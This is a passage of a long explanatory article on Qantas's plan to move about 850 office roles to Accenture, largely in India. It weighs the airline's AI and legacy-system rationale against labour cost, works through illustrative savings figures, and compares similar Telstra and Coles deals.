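The process may vary for no good reason. If one lounge manager approves bills by email, another uses a form and the freight division has its own spreadsheet, the agent needs separate instructions for each, and someone has to keep them up to date. It is usually cheaper to agree on one process and then automate it. This is consistent with Hudson's talk of "fundamentally redesigning" how the work gets done, and with the aim to "reduce duplication" in the memo that Australian Aviation saw.

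### What a new data platform would change

A data platform typically copies information from many applications into one store and gives it consistent names and definitions. It also reduces the number of connections a company has to maintain. Connecting 20 applications directly to one another could take up to 190 links, one for each pair, while connecting each to a central platform takes 20.

An agent checking the laundry's invoice could then find the contract, the purchase order and the delivery record in one place, under one supplier number. A procurement manager could also find out in minutes what the whole group spends on laundry, without asking several departments for their spreadsheets.

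The platform would mostly help the agent read data, though. To pay the laundry, the agent would still have to make a change in the finance system, so Qantas would need to replace that system or give it a modern interface. Someone who understands the records would also have to correct them, or the platform would contain the old mistakes. And well-organised data in one place is more useful to a thief than the same data scattered across dozens of applications, so Qantas would have to protect it better.

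Qantas has announced how many roles are affected, but it does not appear to have said how many of its applications Accenture will replace, or by when. Outsiders will therefore find it much easier to count the jobs lost than to tell whether the systems have improved. Some of the applications presumably support flight operations or the frequent flyer programme and have little to do with the four departments.

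### Which part of the deal each reason supports

Most of Qantas's reasons are good reasons to modernise its systems, but much weaker reasons to move office work to Accenture's staff in India.

| Qantas's reason | Modernising systems and data | Moving office work to India |
|---|---|---|
| AI is changing business quickly | Strong support, since AI works better with connected systems | Little support, since AI can work for a team in either country |
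| Legacy applications don't work together | Strong support | No direct support, since staff in India would have to use the same applications until someone replaces them |
| Data and AI skills are scarce | Strong support for hiring Accenture's specialists | No support, since Qantas already employs people who can do the office work |
| Teams duplicate each other's work | Some support, since shared data makes it easier to merge tasks | Supports having fewer roles, wherever they are |
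| Qantas wants to be more efficient | Some support, through automation and lower maintenance costs | Strong support, if Accenture charges less than Qantas's own staff cost |

The skills argument is the easiest to apply too broadly. A shortage of data engineers is a reason to pay Accenture for data engineers, but not for payroll officers and buyers, who have different skills and are not in short supply at Qantas.

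Qantas's public statement, as Xinhua summarised it, also does not directly link AI to the transfer of corporate services. Qantas connected the modernisation with its growing investment in technology and AI, and listed the transfer as one of the terms of the partnership. It plans to introduce the promised automation after the work has moved.

### The reason for moving work to India

In the parts of the email that news outlets quoted, Hudson told staff where Accenture would do the work but did not explain the choice of location. The closest thing to a reason is the phrase "becoming more efficient".

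That phrase can mean at least two things. If a clerk in Bengaluru takes the same ten minutes to process an invoice as a clerk in Sydney, but for lower pay, Qantas spends less for the same amount of work. If better software cuts the ten minutes to two, Qantas needs less work for each invoice, whichever country the clerk is in. Many executives would call both efficiency. Some of the savings will presumably come from lower pay, though staff could easily have concluded that they would all come from technology, because Hudson mentioned efficiency in the same sentence as modernising technology.

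The wording had also changed since August, when Qantas told HR Leader that it wanted AI to help it "modernise the way we work and deliver better outcomes" for customers and staff. People Matters reported that Qantas gave the broadcaster 9News a similar statement describing the talks as part of a broader modernisation strategy. Neither quoted statement mentioned cost or efficiency, although The Nightly was already reporting that Project iQ was partly intended to cut costs.

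Wanting cheaper invoice processing is nothing to be ashamed of, especially after a year of high fuel costs and lower profits. If Qantas expects Accenture's teams in India to do the work for less, Hudson could have told staff so plainly. That would have been unpleasant to read in an email that also apologised for the uncertainty, but it would have given staff a clearer reason for the decision and the ASU a claim it could question.

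Qantas's best reply is that one supplier should handle both parts of the deal. Accenture may redesign the corporate functions better if it also has to run them, because its own staff will have to deal with any mistakes. It can also reuse what it has learned from other clients. A supplier responsible for both the software and the work has less opportunity to blame somebody else when an invoice goes missing.

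This is a reasonable argument for outsourcing, but it doesn't explain why the work should go to India. Accenture could run a redesigned finance process from Sydney, and it will do some of the transferred work in Australia. It has a practical reason to prefer India, since it already employs large teams there with experience of this kind of work. But it built those teams there largely because labour is cheaper, so this reason also depends on cost.

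Cost is the most likely reason for choosing India, because Qantas does not seem to have publicly given another, such as better quality or longer working hours across two time zones. However, Qantas has published no savings figure that would confirm this.

### What Qantas is building and what it is buying

Hudson had already connected AI with costs in May, at the investor conference that prompted the ASU's letter. She also reportedly said that month that people should not see AI as valuable only for reducing headcount.

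If the report is accurate, Hudson's use of "only" left open the possibility that AI would affect jobs, so the November plan does not contradict the remark. The email is also consistent with it, since Hudson told staff that the deal would let Qantas innovate faster, as International Business Times reported. But faster innovation is hard to measure, and Qantas has not said what it expects to be able to do in 2028, for example, that it can't do now, so for now staff can judge the plan only by the 850 roles.

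Qantas has been more specific about the technology its customers use. In November 2025 it chose Adelaide for a new Product Innovation Centre, with support from the South Australian government. The centre would have more than 420 technology roles within three years and speed up work on digital services for travellers, according to Gourmet on the Road's *Qantas chooses Adelaide as technology hub* (2025), a travel blog's account of the airline's announcement. Qantas planned to open the centre in March 2026, but in August the spokesperson who talked to HR Leader said it would open the following month.

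Qantas said the centre would bring "critical innovation capability in-house", which is nearly the opposite of what it is doing with Accenture. It is hiring its own people to build what passengers see, such as the tools for booking and managing trips, and paying Accenture to rebuild the systems behind those tools and do some of the office work. Many companies divide work this way, since a better app might persuade someone to choose Qantas over Virgin Australia, but a better way of paying suppliers almost certainly won't.

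The Adelaide plan makes a general skills shortage less plausible. Qantas expects to fill more than 420 technology roles there, at an average of about 140 a year, so it evidently thinks it can recruit technical staff in Australia. Qantas could answer that those hires leave it with nobody to spare, and that someone who designs a booking app can't necessarily fix a 30-year-old accounting system. Both points are fair, and they suggest that Qantas could hire only a limited number of people and chose to put them on customer products. That choice reflects its priorities as well as a shortage.

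Even so, Qantas can't outsource all of its back-end expertise. It needs some employees who understand the data well enough to judge Accenture's work, possibly in finance and procurement as well as in technology. The Adelaide team will probably also depend on what Accenture builds. For example, an app can show passengers where their suitcases are only if the baggage system shares its data. If Accenture falls behind on the old systems, some of the new products in Adelaide may be late too.

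## Why move work to India first if AI is meant to do it later?

Uri Gal, a professor at the University of Sydney Business School, questioned the Qantas plan in a Reuters story, *Australian companies face ‘AI washing’ claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring* (Jose and Chen, 2026). If AI can replace these employees, he asked, "why does the work first need to be transferred to another group of employees?" He thought the decision looked like conventional outsourcing.

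Part of the answer is that Qantas has not said AI could do this work today. Xinhua reported that the airline promises automation only over time. Until someone connects the old systems, people will have to do much of the work.

But Qantas's existing staff could keep doing the work at Mascot while Accenture's engineers rebuild the systems. The ASU seems to want something like this. According to The New Daily, it accused Qantas of shifting the jobs to India instead of investing in the technology locally. So the unfinished software doesn't answer Gal's question. The better answer is mostly about money, although moving the work can also make it easier to automate.

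### How the work moves

Neither company has published a schedule for the transfer, but outsourcing firms tend to take over office work in much the same order.

Accenture's analysts would start by documenting the work. They would sit with the accounts team, or watch recordings of their screens, and note every step in paying the laundry bill, including which application holds the contract, which of two supplier numbers is current, and whom to call at the lounge when the towel count is wrong. Most teams already have written instructions, but these are usually out of date. Unusual cases are the hardest to document, and the people who know them best are often the ones losing their jobs.

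After a period under supervision, Accenture's staff work alone, and both companies compare the staff's speed and error rate with agreed targets. Simple data entry might take a few weeks to hand over. Payroll and accounting take longer because some tasks happen only once a year. For example, a team that takes over in August won't close a financial year until the following June.

Accenture will then want to standardise the work. A supplier with many clients earns more if they all approve invoices in the same way, because it can train its staff once and move them between clients. Hudson says Accenture has done this work for "other airlines", and Novaknown concludes from this that Qantas has bought a standard outsourcing product, not a new technology. That description is fair, but it is a weak criticism because most companies would rather not be the first to try a new way of running payroll.

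Automation comes last, once Accenture has one agreed process, written instructions and months of records showing how people handled each unusual case. An AI agent needs much the same information as a new clerk in Bengaluru. The agent takes over the routine invoices, and the clerks handle any it can't process. Accenture needs fewer clerks as the agent improves.

Qantas could document and standardise its own processes in Sydney, and current AI makes the documenting much cheaper than it used to be. But companies put this work off because staff can ask a colleague who knows the answer. A transfer forces them to write everything down by a fixed date, which is a real benefit but an expensive way to get the documentation.

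### Why the cheaper labour comes first

Offshoring jobs first and automating them later is "becoming a common sight in corporate Australia", according to the Australian Financial Review's business column Chanticleer, as reported by Novaknown. Companies have several commercial reasons for doing it in this order.

Savings from lower pay are more predictable than savings from AI. Qantas will know from its contract roughly what the work will cost once Accenture takes over. The AI savings depend on how quickly the two companies can sort out the old software, and big software projects often run late. If this one is two years late, Qantas will at least be paying Indian rates in the meantime.

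Accenture may also be better placed to automate the work. It can build an agent for invoices once and adapt it for many clients, while Qantas would have to pay the whole cost for one airline group. The service fees can also help Accenture recover its upfront investment in the data platforms.

Another reason, which a company is unlikely to give publicly, is that moving the work first reduces its obligations to workers when the work is later automated. If Qantas automates work that its own employees do, it has to consult them, look for other jobs for them and pay redundancy to those who leave. If Accenture automates the same work after the transfer, most of the people who lose their jobs will be Accenture's employees in India, and Qantas will owe them nothing. Qantas would go through consultation and redundancy once and could benefit from two rounds of cuts. No public evidence shows that its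 executives intended this, but the arrangement has this effect either way.

The Chanticleer column's headline, "Qantas just showed you how AI will kill white-collar jobs", is premature because Qantas has set no date for the automation. If the plan stopped after the transfer, the Australian jobs would still be gone, even though AI had taken over little of the work.

### Who keeps the savings from automation

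Automation will lower Accenture's costs. Whether it also lowers Qantas's depends on how Qantas pays.

Suppose that 100 Accenture employees process 500,000 invoices a year, that Qantas pays A$5 million for this, and that an AI agent then takes over 30% of the work. (These figures are invented.)

| How Qantas pays | Qantas's annual bill after automation | What happens to Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| A$50,000 per worker | Falls to A$3.5 million | Loses A$1.5 million in revenue |
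| A$10 per invoice | Stays at A$5 million | Keeps the fee and pays fewer staff |
| A fixed A$5 million | Stays at A$5 million | Keeps the fee and pays fewer staff |

If Qantas paid per worker, its bill would fall with each clerk Accenture replaced, but Accenture would have little reason to automate because it would lose that income. Qantas would have to write the automation into the contract and check that it happened. With a fixed fee or a price per invoice, Accenture would have a strong reason to automate quickly, but it would keep the gain until the two companies reset the terms. A price per invoice would at least lower Qantas's bill if the number of invoices fell, for instance because it bought from fewer suppliers.

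Real contracts often mix these methods and share the gain. Some include automatic price cuts. A cut of 5% a year would reduce the A$5 million bill to about A$3.9 million after five years, whether or not Accenture had automated anything. Others split the savings by a formula or let the client compare the price with what competitors charge.

Qantas has not disclosed its terms. Accenture's upfront investment may suggest that it expects to keep some of the gain from automation, because it has to earn the money back, but it could also do that by charging more per worker. For Qantas, a good rate in 2026 could easily become a bad one by 2030 if it stays fixed while AI keeps making office work cheaper.

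### A worked example of the savings

The example below rests on assumed costs and shows how the choices compare; it is not an estimate of what the deal is worth.

Suppose one role costs Qantas A$130,000 a year in Australia, including superannuation (compulsory pension contributions) and other employment costs, and Accenture charges A$50,000 for the same work. The difference, or labour cost gap, is A$80,000 a year.

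- Moving all 850 roles saves 850 × A$80,000, or A$68 million a year. That is about 3% of Qantas's underlying pre-tax profit of A$2.1 billion.
- Automating 30% of the work in Australia instead removes 255 roles at A$130,000 each and saves about A$33 million.
- Automating 30% after the move removes 255 roles at A$50,000 each, which adds just under A$13 million to the A$68 million.

Automation in Australia saves as much as offshoring alone only if it removes about 62% of the work (80,000 ÷ 130,000). Current AI may well be able to do that for a team that mostly processes invoices, once the systems are connected. It would take longer across four departments running on old software, whereas Qantas can start saving on pay as soon as the work moves.

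The next table extends the example to other levels of automation. The figures are based on Qantas receiving the whole benefit, which it would not under a fixed price. Amounts are in A$ million a year.

| Share of work automated | Saving if the work stays in Australia | Saving if the work moves first | Extra saving from the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 30% | 33.2 | 80.8 | 47.6 |
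| 60% | 66.3 | 93.5 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 99.5 | 106.3 | 6.8 |

On these assumptions, moving the work first always saves more per year, but the advantage shrinks as AI does more, because there is less labour left to buy cheaply. If Qantas believed that AI would soon do 90% of this work, it would be disrupting four departments for an extra A$7 million a year, and the handover could cost a year or two of those extra savings. The move makes much more sense if Qantas expects people to keep doing a large part of the work for several years. That expectation is probably the best answer to Gal's question, though it is somewhat at odds with Hudson's talk of unprecedented speed.

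Cheap labour also weakens the case for automating later. If software cost A$20 million a year to run and removed 30% of the work, it would save A$33 million in Australia and be well worth buying. After the move it would save less than A$13 million, so nobody would buy it for this purpose alone. Accenture might still buy it if it could spread the cost across several clients.

#### Other cost figures

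Only rough cost figures seem to be available. Offshore Watch's *Qantas Airways*, an entry in a tracker critical of Australian companies that send work overseas, uses A$110,000 or more for an Australian employee and A$25,000 for an offshore one. These are general averages, not Qantas data. With these figures, the saving would be about A$72 million and the break-even level of automation about 77%. However, the A$25,000 covers only pay and on-costs. Accenture's price will also include management, offices and a profit margin, which the A$50,000 in the example allows for.

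#### What the example omits

The example ignores software costs on both sides, which matter most for the options that rely on automation. It also assumes that all 850 roles go to India at one price, but some will stay in Australia, where Accenture's rates would be much higher. Qantas may abolish others, saving the full A$130,000 on each without moving the work to India or using AI.

Redundancy is a large one-off cost. If 600 people each received A$74,000, the payout for the hypothetical 12-year employee under the union agreement, Qantas would pay A$44 million, or about eight months of the assumed saving. It would also pay twice for some work during the handover. Three months of double staffing for all 850 roles would cost about A$11 million at Accenture's assumed rate.

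Automation at home would also cause redundancies, though fewer. Qantas could try to avoid them by not replacing people who leave, but this would be slow. About 5% of the group's employees leave each year, according to the investor slides published with its annual results (Qantas, 2026). If office staff leave at the same rate, losing 30% of them would take about seven years.

### How much pressure Qantas is under to cut costs

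Qantas had an expensive year in 2025–26. In August, Qantas (2026) reported that underlying pre-tax profit, which excludes some unusual items, had fallen by A$330 million, or about 14%, to A$2.06 billion. Net profit fell by about 20%.

Fuel was a large part of the problem. The conflict in the Middle East would have added about A$1 billion to Qantas's fuel bill, but hedging offset about A$400 million. The remaining A$610 million was over budget, according to The Queenslander. Qantas recovered another A$190 million, mostly through extra revenue, leaving the A$420 million hit to profit.

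Qantas also cancelled a plan to buy back A$150 million of its own shares. In the annual report (Qantas, 2026), its chair, John Mullen, attributed the cancellation to "the change in conditions". In August the airline expected to spend about A$3.6 billion on fuel in the six months to December. It later raised that estimate by A$150 million, according to The Bull's *Qantas Shares Bounce 21% In Four Weeks, As Relief Rally Gathers Pace* (2026).

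Even so, Qantas is far from a crisis. It paid A$700 million in dividends during the same year and plans to spend at least A$4.3 billion this year, mainly on its fleet. The Accenture deal can also do little to offset the current fuel bill, because the first changes take effect just as the financial year ends in mid-2027, and nearly all of the savings will come later.

Ordinary inflation is a better explanation. Every year Qantas tries to raise revenue or cut costs by enough to offset rising prices and wages, a programme it calls "transformation". It was worth A$455 million in 2025–26, and the target for 2026–27 is about A$475 million. The assumed saving of A$68 million would cover about 14% of that target.

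The August slides list "Enterprise process and AI Procurement optimisation" among the future sources of these benefits. Less than three months before the announcement, then, Qantas told investors that it would use better office processes and AI in procurement to help keep up with inflation. The slide doesn't mention India or Accenture, but it includes this kind of work in a programme with an annual financial target. Staff heard much less about that target than about the speed of technological change.

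#### The share price

Qantas shares rose 6.34% on the day of the announcement, as oil also fell sharply, with Brent crude down to US$91 a barrel. The shares had been recovering for weeks. The Bull puts their four-week gain at 21%, so they had already risen about 14% before that day.

A rough calculation suggests that the deal can't explain the whole rise in the share price. Qantas has about 1.5 billion shares, so a rise of 59 cents added roughly A$900 million to its market value. The assumed saving of A$68 million a year is worth about A$48 million after tax. Qantas shares were trading at about 11.6 times annual earnings, so a permanent saving of that size would add about A$550 million to the company's value, before redundancy and handover costs. The real savings could be larger than assumed, but cheaper oil is a simpler explanation for the rest of the rise.

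### What could go wrong in the transfer

Knowledge could be lost in the handover. The long notice gives staff time to find other work, and those who find it fastest may well be the ones Accenture most needs to learn from. Companies often pay bonuses to key staff who stay until the handover is complete. Even then, someone who has paid the same suppliers for 15 years will forget to mention some details, such as a freight firm that bills twice every January.

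After a few years, Qantas may have hardly anyone left who could take the work back or explain it to another supplier. That would weaken its bargaining position when it wants to renegotiate the price and claim a share of the savings from automation. A well-written contract obliges the supplier to help with a later move, but Qantas would still be without its old accounts team.

Service may get worse because Accenture can meet its targets and still handle difficult cases badly. If it has to pay 95% of invoices on time, the other 5% may include the same supplier every month. The time difference can also cause delays. In the Australian summer, 9 am in Mascot is 3:30 am in Bengaluru, so urgent questions have to wait unless Accenture runs an early shift.

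Mistakes and delays create work for the employees who remain at Qantas. If each transferred role gave them three extra hours of work a week, at the same A$130,000 a year for a 38-hour week, Qantas would lose about A$10,000 a year per role, or an eighth of the assumed saving. These costs are easy to overlook because they don't appear on Accenture's bill and fall on other departments, such as when a lounge manager loses an afternoon to a mistake or delay.

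In 2023 Hudson said Qantas was reviewing its contact centres and might bring more of that work back to Australia, according to Offshore Watch. But matching invoices is different from talking to customers, and a slow reply to a supplier harms the brand less than a slow reply to a stranded passenger.

Qantas's 2025 data breach began with an overseas supplier. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the national privacy regulator, describes the attack in its *Report into preliminary inquiries of Qantas*. On 28 June 2025, someone claiming to be from "Qantas IT help" phoned an employee of the company that ran one of Qantas's overseas contact centres. The caller talked the employee through steps that supposedly closed a support ticket but actually connected the customer database to a tool that copied its contents.

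The attacker obtained about 5.67 million customer records. Most contained names, contact details and frequent flyer information, and about 1.7 million also had details such as addresses or dates of birth. The database held no credit card or passport details. Qantas noticed the unusual activity two days later and cut off access.

The OAIC closed its inquiries without a formal investigation. It found that Qantas had audited the supplier, required its staff to take security training and restricted what they could see. It thought the attack would probably have succeeded anyway, because standard training did not cover this trick and the software's default settings allowed the connection. The software company has since changed those settings.

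The same call could have fooled someone in Sydney, so the breach is weak evidence that workers overseas are less careful. But Qantas took the precautions a regulator would look for and still lost the data. The lawyer Blaine Hattie said in Information Age's *Qantas goes unpunished for staggering data breach* that a company can in theory comply with the Privacy Act while five million people lose their personal information. The same risk applies to the Accenture deal, because every supplier whose staff can log in gives attackers more people to phone.

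In late October 2026, just before the Accenture announcement, a second Qantas supplier told its customers that someone had gained access to one of its systems. The supplier, Amadeus, is a Spanish company that provides booking technology to more than 400 airlines. Qantas was still working out whether its bookings were affected, according to Information Age's *Qantas customers caught up in global airline data breach* (2026). The airline said its own systems remained secure, much as Qantas (2025) had told the stock exchange after the contact centre attack. Both statements may be true, but customers' details can still be exposed when a supplier holds them.

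Accenture's teams may need more sensitive information than the contact centre had. Paying suppliers requires their bank details, and running the payroll would require employees' salaries, home addresses and bank details. Qantas can limit what each person sees and stop them from connecting outside software, but under the Privacy Act it generally remains accountable for what an overseas supplier does with its customers' personal information.

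## What happened when Telstra and Coles made similar deals with Accenture?

Qantas's plan will produce few results before mid-2027, but two other large Australian companies, Telstra and Coles, made deals with Accenture earlier. Telstra's deal was about AI, and ten months after the work began, its partner was proposing to move some of it to India. Coles is sending office work to India and has said little about AI.

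### Telstra's joint venture

Telstra and Accenture announced in January 2025 that they would set up a joint venture, with Accenture owning 60% and Telstra 40%, but Telstra said it would keep control of its data and AI strategy. Telstra is putting in A$100 million a year for seven years, or A$700 million in total. Its technology chief, Kim Krogh Andersen, said Accenture would "invest heavily upfront", but Accenture declined to say how much (Wiggins, 2025, *‘It’s like a marriage’*). Qantas has described Accenture's contribution to its own deal in similar terms, also without giving a figure.

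The venture started in April 2025 with about 1,200 people in Australia and India, almost 600 of them from Telstra. They were data and AI specialists rather than accounts clerks. Telstra's staff also got better terms than Qantas has announced for its own. They could move to the venture with their work and would be offered a job at Telstra when the seven years ended. But the companies said from the start that they expected the venture to become "more efficient and streamlined" over time, which suggested that jobs could be cut.

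Dayle Stevens, the Telstra executive who ran the venture with someone from Accenture, wanted to "reinvent all of our processes with agentic AI", meaning AI that can carry out multi-step tasks on its own. Telstra would begin with two processes but had not yet chosen them, according to iTnews' *Telstra eyes AI multi-agent systems for its processes*. It also hoped to use AI to predict cable faults, write software and process invoices, Wiggins reported. Stevens said people should see a difference within the first year, and Telstra later said the venture was helping it complete a five-year AI plan in about two years.

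### The 209 job cuts at the venture

In February 2026 the venture proposed to cut about 209 positions in Australia, which is about 17% of its original 1,200 people and a larger share of its Australian staff. It would end some of the work and move the rest to its team in India, according to iTnews' *Telstra-Accenture Data and AI joint venture to cut 209 positions*. Croft (2026) reported in *Telstra, Accenture to cut 209 jobs for data and AI venture* that the venture intended to replace only some of the roles with new staff offshore. The venture has not said how many roles it would replace.

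A spokesperson said using Accenture's "specialist hub in India" would deliver the AI plan sooner and, over time, improve "cost efficiencies".

An unnamed source gave iTnews a less flattering explanation, saying the venture had underperformed, partly in introducing AI and partly in making sure that the new data platforms could do what the old ones did. The spokesperson rejected this and said the venture had made "strong progress" in retiring old platforms, setting up rules for responsible AI, simplifying the data and opening a hub in Silicon Valley. One anonymous source is weak evidence, and the venture had an obvious interest in denying the claim. Still, the spokesperson listed only preparations for AI and no AI agents doing a job.

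The cuts matter for any Qantas employee who hopes to keep doing the same work in Sydney for Accenture. Qantas has said that some of the work will stay in Australia, but not for how long. Telstra's specialists worked for a business that Telstra partly owned, on a project it considered central to its strategy, yet within a year some of their work was being moved to India.

#### Telstra's other job cuts

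Telstra was also cutting many jobs outside the venture. On the same day in February, it proposed 631 redundancies in Telstra Enterprise, which serves businesses and governments. Some of that work would go to the Indian technology company Infosys, which would create 254 roles that Telstra expected to stay in Australia. According to Information Age, Telstra put the net loss at 442 roles and said it was not proposing to replace any of them with AI.

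The widely reported figure of 650 job cuts probably comes from adding 442 and 209, which gives 651. Newell wrote in *Supermarket giant Coles follows Qantas with hundreds of jobs to move offshore* that hundreds of those 650 jobs would go to India. According to Telstra, only the venture was moving work there. The Communication Workers Union disagrees, and its *Telstra's Mass Offshoring Gamble* (2026) describes more than 450 other jobs as part of the same offshoring. Information Age reported that Telstra had also shrunk by 2,356 roles during 2025, before the venture proposed any cuts.

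### What Telstra has published about its AI results

Telstra's clearest published progress is in tidying up its data, which Accenture also has to do at Qantas. Telstra retired 15 data platforms in the year to June 2026, according to its *FY26 results* (2026), and wants to cut the remaining 17 to three.

That is real progress, but the venture may not have sped it up. Stevens said in 2025 that Telstra had had nearly 80 platforms a couple of years earlier. It must have had about 32 by mid-2025, when the venture was only just getting going, so it had been retiring roughly 24 a year without it. (The last platforms are probably the hardest to switch off, so the comparison is a little unfair to Accenture.)

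Telstra also uses a great deal of AI. Andersen told investors in August that its systems handle about 15 billion tokens a day, tokens being the short pieces of text that AI models read and write. That was up by more than 275% in a year, and Telstra (2026) said the growth had not raised its costs. Andersen also said where the tokens go:

- 56% to dealing with customers, including tools for the staff who serve them
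- 24% to writing software
- 12% to running the network
- 8% to cyber security

These shares add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for finance, human resources or procurement. The figures may well omit the AI inside ordinary office software, which Telstra's chief executive, Vicki Brady, listed separately and which accounts staff presumably use. But Telstra, which has a A$700 million AI venture, chose not to start with the back office. Andersen said it had picked the areas it did because it saw the most value in them.

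It is also hard to tell which results came from the venture. Telstra says that AskTelstra, an assistant for more than 8,000 front-line staff, has cut the average customer call by over a minute. But Telstra built AskTelstra itself and was already promoting it when it announced the venture. In October 2026, Telstra began using an AI agent to reconcile bills, the closest match in its announcements to the invoice work at Qantas. Its partner on the agent was a new Microsoft consulting unit, according to iTnews' *Telstra deploys billing reconciliation AI agent*.

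Telstra does not seem to have published a savings figure for the venture, or any AI result credited to the venture alone. The speeches that Brady and the finance chief prepared for the August results don't appear to mention the venture. Telstra still planned to speed up "agentic customer care", among other projects, over the following year. The two-year plan runs until about April 2027, so it is too early to call the venture a failure. But Stevens's first year is over, and outsiders can see the 209 job cuts much more clearly than the difference people were supposed to notice.

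### Coles's expanded deal

Coles confirmed on 7 August 2026 that it would hand more office work to Accenture, covering marketing, finance, human resources and technology. Coles would say only that the deal affected "several hundreds" of roles, AAP reported. Jha (2026) reports in *Coles to shift head office roles to India under expanded Accenture agreement* that the Australian Financial Review put the figure at up to 1,000, and that Accenture's Australian teams would take on some of the work.

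Coles gave competition as its main reason. It said new global players were entering the market, customers expected "seamless, personalised, digital experiences", and it needed skills from around the world to provide them. A spokesperson added that the arrangement would reduce costs, according to iTnews' *Coles' tech teams to be impacted as outsourcing to Accenture deepens*. Coles said this would benefit shoppers by helping to keep prices down. In the statements that news outlets quoted, Coles did not mention AI, though it did say that technology was changing how people shop.

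As at Qantas, the skills argument fits technology staff better than payroll officers. Black reports in *Supermarket giant raked over coals for shedding jobs* that Scott Cowen of the ASU rejected it altogether and said Coles just wanted to spend less on its staff. Coles also said jobs in new stores would more than make up for the losses, much as Qantas points to its operational hiring.

In 2019 Accenture agreed to help with a Coles programme to save A$1 billion through new technology and job cuts. The programme included more automation in "support functions" and AI for ordering stock, according to iTnews' *Coles brings Accenture into Smarter Selling transformation*. Even earlier, long before AI could have been given as the reason, iTnews' *CIO exits as Coles steps up offshoring* cited sources who said Accenture was in line to process Coles's supplier payments offshore.

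In 2019, Coles set out to automate its support functions with Accenture's help. Seven years later, people were still doing enough of that work for hundreds of jobs to be worth moving, so automation expected "in time" can take many years. AI can do far more of the work now than in 2019, so Qantas may not have to wait as long.

### The three deals compared

| | Telstra | Coles | Qantas |
|---|---|---|---|
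| Functions | Data and AI | Marketing, finance, human resources, technology | Finance, procurement, human resources and marketing first |
| Roles | About 209 cuts proposed | "Several hundreds" | About 850 affected |
| Destination | Some work to the venture's team in India, some abolished | Accenture in India and Australia | Accenture, mostly in India |
| Stated reason | A faster AI plan, and later cost as well | Competition, skills and lower costs | The speed of AI, old systems and efficiency |
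| AI promised | Agents to reinvent every process | None in its quoted statements | Automation and AI "in time" |
| AI delivered | Fewer data platforms and wide use in customer service and software, with the venture's share unclear | Nothing to measure | Nothing yet |

Coles is the more useful comparison for the office work. Coles and Qantas are moving three of the same functions to Accenture, largely in India, and announced their plans about three months apart. Qantas said AI made the change urgent, while Coles cited competition and cost. Coles found this kind of deal worthwhile without giving AI as a reason, and Qantas probably could have too. That is fairly good evidence that AI was not necessary for Qantas's transfer, but much weaker evidence that AI played no part in it, because two companies can do the same thing for different reasons.

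The comparison is also flawed because it tests what the companies announced, not what they are planning. Coles may have automation plans that it chose to leave out of a statement about job losses. Accenture will presumably want to automate Coles's invoices once it has them, whatever Coles told the press. Even the coverage followed the companies' framing. iTnews described the Coles deal as outsourcing in its headline, but its headline for the Qantas deal was *Qantas taps Accenture for major IT and data modernisation*.

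Coles is moving its office work without having given old systems as a reason. Qantas could reply that its own systems are in a different state. It has more than 1,000 legacy applications to sort out, while Coles may have less left to modernise because Accenture was already working on Coles's SAP software in 2019. This may well be true, and it would explain why Hudson said so much more about technology.

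The timing is a better argument for AI as a cause. Indian accountants have been cheaper than Australian ones for decades, so the labour cost gap can explain why the work is going to India but not why it is going in 2026. AI might explain the timing, because it makes documenting the work for a handover cheaper and has led many boards to believe they need to redesign their offices anyway. A simpler explanation in Coles's case is that its main rival, Woolworths, announced a similar plan in June, and Coles followed in August.

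If AI is really behind the Qantas plan, the number of Accenture staff doing Qantas's work should fall faster than the number doing Coles's. Comparing the two over time would be a fairer test, but neither Qantas nor Coles has promised to publish the numbers, and Telstra's example gives little reason to expect that they will.

### Other Australian offshoring in 2026

Several other companies moved office or technology work overseas in the same year, not all of them through Accenture. At National Australia Bank, the bank workers' union said in March that the business division would lose 170 staff in Australia and gain 237 in India and Vietnam, according to the University of Sydney. If so, the bank was adding 67 people overall, which is not what you would expect from automation. Woolworths confirmed in June that it would send some of its 10,000 corporate jobs offshore, reportedly including hundreds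 in finance, human resources and IT. AI seems to have had the most direct role at the office supplies chain Officeworks, which announced cuts in May. It was expected to replace some of the staff, while workers in India and the Philippines took over the work of others. The hardware chain Bunnings followed in November. Information Age's *Bunnings to axe 350 tech jobs in offshoring deal* (2026) reports that the work will go to India and the Philippines under the Indian consulting firm Tata.

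### The "corporate brain" argument

Companies have sent call centres and data entry overseas for decades without much visible harm to their own expertise. Business academics Vikas Kumar of the University of Sydney and Helena Li argue that this round is different in their "corporate brain" article, which UTS (2026) also published. Companies are now moving AI, analytics, cyber security and finance, which, they argue, help a company learn about its customers and develop new products. Australia could keep the brands and customers while gradually losing the people who know how to run the businesses. It could also lose the junior jobs in which graduates learn enough to become managers.

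The argument fits Telstra much better than Qantas, because the venture's staff were building the systems that Telstra says its future depends on. That work is much closer to a corporate brain than matching laundry invoices for Qantas.

The companies answer that, besides cutting costs, they need specialised skills and have to stay competitive. Woolworths added that the changes would help it keep lowering prices. Kumar and Li accept some of this, writing that technology workers in Australia are expensive and often hard to recruit, while India, Vietnam and the Philippines have large numbers of highly skilled engineers. Stevens told Wiggins that Telstra "couldn't work out how to go fast enough" on AI by itself. Telstra International, which made separate cuts, said that changing its processes internally "would take years", according to Information Age.

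The Telstra venture then proposed to cut 209 data and AI positions in Australia, which weakens the skills explanation. Some of those people may have had the wrong skills for the next stage, but Australia can't be very short of specialists if a company is letting that many of them go. The cost of employing specialists there is probably a bigger part of the problem than the difficulty of recruiting them.

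The two sides are also partly talking about different things. The companies are describing what is good for each of them, and they may be right, while Kumar and Li are worried about what happens when they all send junior jobs overseas. A company that moves its junior finance jobs to India saves money now and can still hire an experienced manager in Sydney later, as long as some other company has trained one. If every large employer relies on the others to do the training, there will eventually be no experienced managers to hire.

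Kumar and Li want employers to be open about which work they are moving and to invest in training graduates. Keeping the work in Australia would not be enough, because AI can increasingly do the same junior tasks anywhere. A graduate who would have started by checking invoices at Mascot loses that job whether it moves to India or AI does it, and will need another way to learn the trade.

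## Is it fair to call the Qantas cuts "AI washing"?

AI washing means attributing job cuts to AI when the main cause is something else, such as cost-cutting or offshoring. The word "main" leaves room for AI to play some part, and people who use the term about Qantas could mean any of three things:

- AI plays no part in the plan.
- AI will play a part later but did not cause these cuts.
- Qantas talks about AI to make ordinary cost-cutting look better.

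A company might intend to automate its accounts department and still talk about AI more than it needs to, because AI sounds better than cheap labour. So the claim that a company is talking about AI for appearances can be true even if AI does play a part.

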